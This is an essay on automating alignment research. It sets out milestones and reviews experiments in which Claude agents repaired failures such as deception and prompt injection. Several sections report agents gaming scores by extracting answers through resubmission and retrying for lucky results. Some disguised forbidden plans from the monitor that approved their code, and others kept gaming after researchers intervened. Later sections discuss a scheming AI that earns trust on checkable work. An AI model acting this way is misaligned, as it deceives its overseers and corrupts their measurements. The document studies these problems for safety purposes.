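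People do not really set the direction of the research if they see only five proposals, all written by the same model. This could happen if agents propose projects and people choose among them, much as Leike suggested in 2022. A task statement could require some of the proposals to come from people, and the developer could publish how often people rejected the agents' favourite. If people never rejected it, they may no longer be making the decision.

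### Rewriting a vague promise

OpenAI has written that "automated research could help us solve alignment". It offered this as a reason for building an automated researcher, not as a commitment, and no result could show it to be false. An invented task statement on one small part of the problem might read:

- *Question:* Which of five named training methods most reduces sycophancy in our current model without lowering its general abilities?
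- *Output:* The five trained models, the code, the records of every run including failures, and a report ranking the methods.
- *Check:* A program scores the models on questions the agents have never seen. A researcher from another team then repeats the training with the winning method.
- *Use:* If the result holds up, our training team will try the method on the next model. We will not cite the result as evidence that the model is safe.
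- *Decisions that stay with people:* Choosing the sycophancy test, deciding how much loss of ability is acceptable, and approving the method for any model we release.

Someone with access to the project's records could tell if the developer had failed to follow this statement, for instance by letting agents choose the test or by skipping the repeat. If the statement also included a date and a passing score, it could serve as a milestone.

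A developer might write statements like this only for tasks whose results are easy to measure. Epoch AI calls a similar habit among forecasters "streetlighting". The best protection is for the plan to also name the tasks that people will keep. Readers can then see whether anyone is responsible for designing benchmarks or judging safety cases.

Task lists can also go out of date. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to write memos for each other, and that they might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. A task statement will last longer if it specifies the output and its use and leaves the steps to the AI system. Someone will still have to decide whether to rely on the research, however it gets done.

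## Milestones, dates and how to tell they have been met

A passing score and a date let outsiders settle whether a developer has done what its task statement promised, provided that the developer also fixed the conditions of the test beforehand. A complete milestone has seven parts:

- *System:* the model, its tools and the computing power it may use. Without this, a developer could pass with a setup too expensive for everyday research.
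- *Task set:* the exact tasks, or a rule for drawing them from a larger pool.
- *Length:* how long the tasks would take a skilled person. Someone has to time people doing them, and this is rare. METR noted in July 2026 that most good benchmarks of AI research give no human score for comparison, or only one for people who worked for 8 or 40 hours.
- *Threshold:* the share of tasks that the system must complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which tracked how fast task lengths were doubling, used 50 percent. That is fine for following a trend but much too low for research that nobody will redo.
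- *Human help:* how often people may correct or redirect the system.
- *Grader:* who decides whether a task succeeded, and from what evidence. Asking staff for their impressions is a weak method. In May 2026 METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report and concluded that its survey on model use was little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions inaccurately.
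- *Date:* the day by which the system must pass.

Developers more often publish activity measures, such as hours of agent work or lines of code, which are easy to collect but can rise without the research getting any better. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but this does not mean that research at OpenAI was going 50 times faster.

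Part of the reason is that research has many steps, and AI does not speed them all up equally. Suppose that writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole job then goes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

times as fast, and even instant coding could only double the speed. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses similar reasoning to explain why a jump in Anthropic's code output need not mean an equal jump in research speed. Anthropic has run into this limit itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck there. Some of the extra code may also be worth very little, since, as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out, AI makes low-value code cheap to produce.

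### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

OpenAI set the best-known dated goal for automated research. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person "a few days".

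The table compares the two announcements with the seven parts of a milestone.

| Part | October 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System | An AI research assistant | "A system"; the evidence concerns the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use |
| Task set | Not stated | "Well-defined research tasks", with no list |
| Length | Not stated | Up to "a few days" |
| Threshold | "Intern-level" | "Can carry out", with no success rate |
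| Human help | Not stated | "Under human direction", with no limit |
| Grader | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Date | September 2026 | Declared met on 6 September |

Altman gave a clear date but only a rough standard, since an intern could be a second-year undergraduate or someone about to finish a doctorate. OpenAI published its definition when it declared success, too late for anyone to object that the goal was too easy. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the company also took the measurements and graded the result.

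It is hard to see how a capable system could fail to meet this definition. A system "can carry out" suitable tasks even if it completes only one in ten, and a person may intervene as often as necessary. In the six months before the announcement, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. OpenAI's post does not discuss success rates for tasks lasting several days, which are the most demanding part of its definition.

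OpenAI may still be right that its agents are as useful as interns. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped holding sessions. In July, the senior OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

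Brown's remark suggests a better test. OpenAI could have given the same twenty research projects to its summer interns and its agents, and asked researchers to grade the results without knowing who had produced them. If the agents' work scored at least as well on average as the interns', OpenAI would have met its goal. It could have announced this test in October 2025, because the test doesn't depend on how the 2026 models work.

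### How delegation changes the figures

OpenAI's September post also reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. The later figure of 5.7 uses the same measure. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the measure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Time an agent spends repeating the same mistake also counts towards the total.

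Success rates are more informative. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's November report. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The gap described earlier, between 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing code to run and serve models, comes from the same report.

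Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, so these rates can rise even if the agents don't improve. A fixed test would avoid this problem. Suppose half of the delegated tasks are monitoring and half are serving code. At the success rates above, agents would succeed 52 percent of the time overall. If researchers learned to delegate more monitoring, and it made up 80 percent of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to 68 percent.

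The success rate could also understate progress. As agents improve, researchers may trust them with harder tasks, so the rate could stay flat while the agents get much better. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The agents have probably improved, since success rates rose for both task lengths and METR's tests also show rapid gains, but nobody can tell from OpenAI's figures how much of the rise comes from better agents. OpenAI could find out by giving each new model the same few hundred past tasks.

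How tasks are graded matters too. In its September post, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success-rate charts. Excluding them is reasonable for debugging, where the program usually either runs or doesn't, but in alignment research uncertain outcomes are common and often important. If an agent wrote a plausible but subtly wrong argument about a model's honesty, that task might be left out of the success rate.

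### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's measures

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026 comes from a different method. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude rated each category on Epoch AI's automation scale. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

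Researchers can't raise this figure by delegating only easy tasks, as they could with OpenAI's success rates, because Anthropic sampled its research and development work in general. But Claude is rating its own contribution, and copies of one model may share the same blind spots. The figure also depends on where Anthropic draws the line. It was under 1 percent in February, but the rise since then may not reflect a sudden change, because many tasks could have been just below the line in February and just above it in August. Over 90 percent of the work now involves at least close collaboration with AI, and Claude does none of the measured work fully autonomously.

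Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88 percent of Google DeepMind's code changes in October still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. The remaining 12 percent is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 26 percent, because Google counts code changes and Anthropic counts research tasks. A task that Claude leads still has a human supervisor, so Google might well include the same work in its 88 percent.

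None of these figures isolates alignment research, so Anthropic could reach 50 percent by automating only the work that makes Claude more capable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also covers the company's research as a whole. Its central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR has published no such estimate for alignment.

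OpenAI comes closest to a separate figure. It reports that contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose 77 percent between January and September. OpenAI attributes the rise partly to new hires and to staff who moved into safety work after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The figure measures where researchers directed their effort, not whether the research succeeded or how much of it agents did.

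### A sample ladder

A developer could set milestones for alignment research, starting with work that can be clearly scored and moving on to work that depends on judgment. If its AI agents met the early milestones but not the later ones, the developer would know to let them run experiments but not choose the research agenda.

Current models are weakest at the top of such a ladder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's tests of how long a task AI systems can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Good tests of this kind are scarce, and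 Britain's AI Security Institute is calling for benchmarks of research tasks that have no single checkable answer, such as giving research advice.

The five milestones below are invented, and a developer would need to adjust the numbers after trying the tests on people. The same rules apply to all five. The developer names the model, its tools and its computing budget a month ahead. An outside evaluator sets the tasks, keeps them secret, and grades and publishes the results, whatever they are. Agents receive written instructions and no further help.

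The developer also gets only one attempt at each date. If the pass mark is 40 tasks out of 50 and the agents' true success rate is 70 percent, they would have about an 8 percent chance of passing by luck. If the developer could try five times with new tasks and report only the best result, the chance would rise to about 34 percent.

*By March 2027, agents can repair known alignment failures.* The evaluator chooses ten failures, such as sycophancy, that would each take an experienced researcher about a week to address. For at least eight of them, the agents must close half the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score (for example, by raising it from 60 percent to 80) without noticeably harming the model's general abilities. Anthropic has already run similar experiments with automated alignment researchers, so this milestone is achievable.

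The agents could game the test by training the model on similar questions, so the evaluator should score the model in a different setting, such as long conversations instead of single questions. A repair might also be temporary, so the evaluator should train the repaired model further and test it again. Anthropic did not test whether its agents' improvements survived extensive further training on other tasks.

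*By June 2027, agents can find errors in alignment research.* This is the earlier example with the missing parts filled in. The evaluator plants one error in each of 50 unpublished papers that take a researcher about a day to check, and the agents must find at least 40 of the errors. An agent could pass by objecting to every paragraph, so the milestone also needs a limit, perhaps two false alarms per paper. The developer might press for obvious errors, such as a minus sign in the wrong place. To guard against this, the evaluator could first show the papers to human reviewers and make sure that at least half of the planted errors are ones that most reviewers missed.

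*By September 2027, agents can discover a hidden aim in a model.* The evaluator takes ten copies of a model and secretly trains some of them to pursue a hidden aim, such as steering users towards a particular company's products. The agents have three days to identify which copies have a hidden aim and what it is, a job that might take a human team two weeks. They must be right about at least nine of the ten copies.

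The agents might pass by finding leftover training files, so the evaluator must give them nothing but the models. They might also learn what sort of aims evaluators tend to plant, so the evaluator should vary the aims each time. Even a pass without these shortcuts would be limited evidence, because an aim that a model develops by itself during training may be harder to find than a planted one.

*By December 2027, agents can tell which research is worth doing.* The evaluator collects forty pairs of proposals for alignment projects that research groups have finished but not yet published. For each pair, experts who know the results decide which project was more useful. The agents see only the proposals and must pick the more useful project at least as often as experienced researchers who spend an hour on each pair.

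Anthropic's alignment researchers have begun testing models on a similar task, which they consider especially important because a poor initial direction can waste so much time. Models have shown signs of progress on related skills. On an internal Anthropic test of choosing the next step in a research project, they improved from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web.

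This test would be easy to contaminate. When METR studied a public contest to train a small language model quickly, it warned that the relevant ideas might already be in a model's training data. A model trained on the projects' internal discussions could pass without any research judgment, so the evaluator should use projects from groups outside the company. METR also warned about survivorship bias, because the record mostly shows ideas that worked. Including finished projects that failed would help, but the test still couldn't show whether agents would recognise a good idea that no research group had been willing to try.

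*By March 2028, agents can design useful alignment tests.* OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by the same month. The agents submit ten new tests for misaligned behaviour, and the evaluator mixes them with ten by experienced researchers who each had two weeks. Outside alignment researchers then decide which tests they would use in their own work, without knowing where each one came from. The milestone is met if they choose at least five of the agents' tests, and at least as many of the agents' tests as of the human researchers'. The minimum of five prevents the agents from passing because all the tests are poor.

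A developer could have its agents generate thousands of tests and ask its staff to pick the best ten. The rule against human help forbids this, but the evaluator would need access to the project's records to enforce it. Agents might also get better at writing persuasive descriptions of tests than at designing them. The evaluator should therefore run every test on models with known faults before the outside researchers vote, and show them how many of those faults each test detected.

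## What experiments with automated alignment researchers have measured

Of the five sample milestones, repairing known alignment failures has the most evidence behind it. Most of that evidence comes from two 2026 studies conducted through the Anthropic Fellows Program. In both, teams of Claude agents invented training methods, tried them on small open models and kept the ones that raised a score.

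### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

Researchers can study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by training a strong model on labels produced by a weaker one. Some of those labels are wrong. If the strong model learns to reproduce the weak model's labels, mistakes included, it ends up no better than the weak model. Ideally, it does as well as if it had trained on the correct labels.

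Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents in April 2026. The teacher was a model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the student had 4 billion. Each example contained two chatbot replies, and the models had to predict which one people preferred. The score for a method was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

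PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent, and the ceiling is 80 percent, the student's PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours in total. Their work cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

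The comparison between the people and the agents was uneven. Two people worked eight-hour days for a week, a total of 112 hours, which was about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

Each agent worked separately but shared its findings and code with the others. The researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. Without different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human baseline. The agents also performed worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow. Without one, they tested ideas on a small scale before running a full experiment.

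Some of the agents' ideas were unusual. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, favoured examples whose labels matched those of examples with similar internal representations in the strong model. Wen and colleagues could still understand all the methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

The best method also worked on new subjects. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports a PGR of 0.94 for judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 for judging code, about double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at judging code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses from before training, which were much poorer for code.

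The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have been tested at this scale. The researchers suspect they adapted the method badly by asking Sonnet 4 only for a quick choice between two replies, which gave too weak a signal. The study therefore has no example of such a method working on a large model, though one failed attempt is little evidence that none can.

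Another limit is that researchers can calculate PGR only if they know the right answers, and people supervising a system more capable than themselves often won't. Those supervisors would have to trust a method because it had worked in tests like this one. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents for research that has no clear score, such as planning a project. That would be far more useful than a high PGR on chatbot replies, but this experiment didn't test it.

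### How the agents gamed the score

The researchers had tried to remove shortcuts from the tasks in advance. The agents found several anyway, and the researchers had predicted none of them:

- In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. It told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher.
- In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also grouped solutions by which AI model had written them and worked out which groups were more often correct.
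- Agents trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting settings, kept the luckiest one, and used it to train the next.
- Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system. An agent could change its answer to a single test question, resubmit everything, and see whether the score went up. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Because the mathematics and coding tasks had so many shortcuts, the agents searched for methods only on the chat task. Limiting how often they could submit didn't help much, because they used their submissions more carefully. The cheating stopped only at very strict limits, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

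Testing on harder questions of the same kind didn't expose the shortcuts either, because they worked there too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying agents' methods on entirely new datasets. They also acknowledge that allowing unlimited submissions made their final test more like practice material. The best method's scores on new subjects, 0.94 and 0.47, are therefore a better guide to how well it works than its 0.97, although the researchers adjusted its settings for each subject.

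### Repairing ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave newer agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, a problem closer to everyday alignment work. They took ten known failures and, for each one, chose a small open model with plenty of room to improve. Four other agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated alignment researchers then worked in parallel, each repeating these steps:

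1. The agent reads the survey and the results so far, searches the web, and picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it has any results.
3. An AI monitor reads the code. It rejects the method if the code uses test data, copies the answers of a stronger model, or differs from the paper.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one high-end AI chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can see it.

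The agents worked for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped improving. The April agents had extracted the correct answers, but doing so was much harder for these agents because they never saw the test questions and submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated a closed fraction, the same "share of the gap" that the sample milestone for repairs uses:

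closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the repair, and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 60 percent of the gap.

The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean so that agents can't get a good score by ignoring the hardest one. For three benchmarks, the geometric mean is the cube root of the three fractions multiplied together. Suppose a method closes 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third. The ordinary average is 40 percent, but the geometric mean is ∛(0.6 × 0.6 × 0) = 0. If the method closes 5 percent on the third, the geometric mean is ∛(0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05), or about 26 percent.

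In a separate experiment, a team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The agents had only one benchmark to improve, and they closed 71 percent of the gap on it. When the same method was tested on two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2 percent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12 percent on the other.

The table gives the main results, which appeared in the first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

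| Alignment failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Satisfies the measure of success but misses the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that it otherwise treats as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
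| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
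| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user | 26% |

The agents closed at least half the gap for six of the ten failures. The sample milestone for March 2027 requires eight, measured in a setting the agents didn't train for, so these agents would have narrowly missed it.

### Whether the repairs hold up elsewhere

For each of the ten failures, the researchers held out one benchmark that they never mentioned to the agents. The one for prompt injection tested a model that was using tools. The agents' top method beat the unrepaired model on all ten held-out benchmarks.

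The researchers also used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, trying to provoke the bad behaviour. A judge, also an AI model, then rates the worst thing the tested model did from 1 to 10, with 10 the most harmful. The repaired models did better than the originals for almost every failure and length of conversation.

The size of the improvement varied a lot. In three-turn conversations, the best repair for prompt injection lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1. The best repair for deception lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, though it had closed 82 percent of the gap on the benchmarks. A developer that published only the benchmark result would make the deception repair look much more effective than it did in the audit.

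The audits give another reason to doubt high scores. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did as well in the audit as the winner (5.4 against 5.7, within the margin of error). On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they treat the pattern as an open question. If it is real, the agents' later improvements on the benchmarks made the models hardly any safer.

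The repairs also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though the largest had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Some repairs may have made the models worse at following instructions. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. Instruction-following scores still fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the test was too small to tell drops of that size from chance, so the methods passed. The researchers wrote in the paper's first version that the methods preserved general capability, and changed this to "largely preserving" in the revised version.

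### The comparison with human researchers

For a human baseline, 28 researchers wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had up to eight hours per proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On jailbreaks, the agents' method closed 67 percent of the gap, against 10 percent for the best human proposal. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

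The human researchers never found out how their ideas performed, so they couldn't fix a method that needed only one small correction. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and learned from each result. Picking the best of 150 also inflates the agents' score. If all the methods were equally good and each measurement had a typical random error of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

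In its announcement, Anthropic put the contrast more starkly, reporting that agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and people closed 20 percent. The 85 percent is an average of the winning methods from several runs, but the 20 percent is an average of all six human proposals, including the weak ones. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal, and both were based on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure.

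Another experiment is more informative about what people can contribute. The researchers started 30 runs from a human proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and both groups did about equally well. When the researchers gave each of five agents a different human proposal on jailbreaks, the agents tried a wider range of methods at first but had converged on similar methods after about 20 attempts.

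This suggests that agents working on a well-studied failure don't need a person to tell them where to start. It doesn't show that they can do without human ideas, because every team began by reading the published research. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used a single published technique. The agents were very good at refining it, but a failure that nobody has written about would be a harder test.

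### Cheating under closer supervision

An AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved their code. Some did more than one of these. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure, and the researchers excluded all 39 from the reported results.

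The true rate could be higher than 2.4 percent. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because such attempts still tend to show up in Opus 4.8's written reasoning. Anthropic warns that this might not be true of future models.

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, a separate organisation, has seen similar behaviour. Its post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes groups of four to six Claude agents that worked for about 16 hours on each task. In one run, the agents had to teach a model new concepts. Their score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the team had questioned the agents partway through and found that one had decided the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries in a row to exploit that noise.

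A commenter on the post told Claude that only a hidden test counted, but Claude still used its last 13 submissions to try one algorithm with different random settings.

### Aligning a more capable Claude model

The most ambitious experiment in the August study used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 was allowed to create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score in a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent.

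This is much better evidence about large models than the single failed trial with Sonnet 4, but the comparison favours the agent. It spent 60 hours improving its score on the same kind of audit that the researchers used to judge the result. Anthropic calls the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure has to prevent many other kinds of misbehaviour as well. The early model had also received some alignment training already, and Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than Opus 4.8. They score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A developer relying on the bootstrapping strategy may need it to work across much larger gaps in capability.

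### Choosing what to measure

In both Anthropic studies, people decided what counted as success, which took a lot of work. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 model responses before accepting a benchmark. They also had to anticipate how agents might raise their scores in unwanted ways.

In a week-long experiment, twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The easiest way to make a model look safer is to have it refuse more requests, so the researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. The best version that passed this check scored 21.6 out of 100, while the best that failed it scored 48.0. Without the check, the agents would have delivered a model that looked more than twice as improved but refused more harmless requests.

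Agents do not yet seem able to take over benchmark creation. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) examined how people and AI agents create benchmarks together and found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. The agents were also poor at finding where another system had gamed a test.

Arcadia Impact got a worse result when it tried a task with no natural score. It asked agents to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers, and had an AI judge rate each draft. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had discovered that the judge's ratings were noisy and were resubmitting the same text to get a higher rating. They continued to prioritize the score after the researchers intervened, and a second run with a different Claude model had a similar result. The team notes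 that telling the agents what to conclude may have encouraged them to treat the task as a game.

In Arcadia Impact's most successful run, though, the official score turned out to be useless. Agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that later training wouldn't remove it. They got top marks almost immediately, so they invented harder tests of their own and used them to find a better method. The same thing happened when the team repeated the experiment. Agents can therefore sometimes improve on a bad measure, at least for a concrete technical goal.

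Chen and colleagues later narrowed the claim in their paper's title by dropping "Reliably" and changing "Alignment Failures" to "Well-characterized Alignment Failures". The new title fits the evidence better because the agents need a benchmark to work on, and some failures are too new or too rare to have one.

Even failures that people can define may be slow to measure. The agents could try about 150 methods because each took half an hour to train. Anthropic suggests that running so many experiments may partly make up for a lack of research judgment. But some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and Chen and colleagues expect alignment research on these to progress more slowly than research on capabilities. An agent that has time for only five experiments needs good research judgment to choose them.

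## Criteria for trusting research done by AI systems

Anthropic's agents repaired alignment failures under unusually good conditions, because a program could score every attempt. Anthropic gives this as a reason the work was comparatively safe to automate, because each fix was measured against an objective benchmark instead of being judged by a fallible person. Much alignment research has no such benchmark, so a developer needs trust criteria, the conditions a result must meet before anyone relies on it.

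Suppose an agent reports that a new monitor catches 95 percent of a model's attempts to cheat on coding tasks. Before using the monitor, a developer should ask three questions:

- *Is the result correct?* If so, other researchers who run the same test should also get about 95 percent.
- *Is it complete?* The agent may have left out a common way of cheating, or failed to mention that the monitor also flags a third of all honest work.
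- *Did the agent work in good faith?* It may have tried twenty versions of the test and reported only the most flattering one.

A trust criterion that requires only a successful repeat would cover the first question and miss the other two.

### Judging the research and judging the researcher

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. If professors write a textbook on string theory, another physicist can check the equations. Someone who can't follow the equations can still ask who the professors are and how they work. Most evaluation combines the two. Researchers usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work. They have much less evidence of this about an AI system, so they need to check its research more closely than a colleague's.

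How closely people can check AI systems' research depends on the subject. In the easiest cases, the work succeeds if a number goes up. Most experimental science is harder to check because people also have to interpret the results, but Carlsmith thinks they have a good record of doing so in fields such as physics and biology, where new experiments and mathematics can settle disputes. He uses "conceptual research" for work that neither experiments nor formal methods can settle, which leaves people only able to think and argue about it. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are mostly conceptual research, and experts in them disagree for generations. Einstein's theory of relativity was not, because it made predictions that people could test.

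Carlsmith wants to automate experimental and formally checkable alignment research first because people are more likely to notice when it goes wrong. He also expects this research to help with conceptual research later. Large numbers of AI agents could test which methods help people judge difficult work, study how a model's behaviour on tasks that people can check predicts its behaviour on tasks they can't, and improve tools for examining a model's internal workings. With enough such evidence, people might reasonably trust an AI system's conceptual work without being able to check all of it.

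Carlsmith admits that such methods may have limits. A huge team of untrained crowd workers probably couldn't evaluate a new result in string theory, even if someone split the job into small pieces and AI systems debated each one in front of them. Human experts could one day be just as unable to evaluate AI-produced research. But he only asks them to evaluate work at about the level of the best human researchers, which should be much easier than evaluating a superintelligence.

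A critic who replied to Carlsmith online argues that even ordinary science depends on conceptual judgment. The critic had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would probably have confirmed both. The critic's explanation was that one group had measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between two cells and wrongly assumed this was the same as reabsorption. Carlsmith answered that an experiment can test this explanation once somebody suggests it, and the critic replied that somebody has to suggest it first. As with gaps in a safety case, people can't verify an AI system's claim that nothing is missing.

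Carlsmith's best response is that the same problem affects biology and capability research, so companies have strong commercial reasons to solve it. That is a reason to expect progress eventually, but in the meantime developers need to check both conceptual and experimental work for missing ideas.

Research done by an AI system is harder to trust if the system may be scheming. Such a system could behave well on every task people can check so that they trust it with the tasks they can't, which makes evidence about the research process much less reliable. People then have to rely on checking the research itself, and the checks have to catch errors that the system chose because they were hard to find. Good work in other fields is also less reassuring, since a schemer might do honest biology research but deliberately poor alignment research. Researchers study deliberate sabotage to learn how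 well reviewers can detect it.

Carlsmith thinks a developer that suspects an AI system of scheming should first look for another plan, such as holding back more capable models. If the developer has to use the system anyway, it should do so only temporarily and only for research that people can check very thoroughly, mostly experiments and proofs.

### How honest mistakes could defeat the plan

Bowkis and colleagues set scheming aside and argue that automated alignment research could still lead to disaster. Their argument has six steps:

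1. Before deploying a new AI system, a developer needs to estimate the probability that it is scheming. The estimate must be low, and it must also be accurate.
2. To make the estimate, somebody has to do hard-to-supervise tasks, which are research tasks with no objective score, where flawed human judgment may let errors pass. The most important are deciding what indirect tests reveal about the system and combining many pieces of evidence.
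3. Because human judgment on these tasks is flawed in systematic ways, AI systems that learn from it will make errors that human reviewers tend to miss.
4. These errors will be harder to find than the errors in human research.
5. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. In alignment, a developer may deploy a dangerous system before that happens.
6. AI systems therefore have to do hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time, and nobody yet knows how to train them to.

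A task can lack a clear rule for success and still be easy to supervise. People can reliably tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though they would struggle to write down how they know. Judging whether an experiment on a small model reveals anything about a much larger one is harder to supervise, because experts disagree and may all be wrong.

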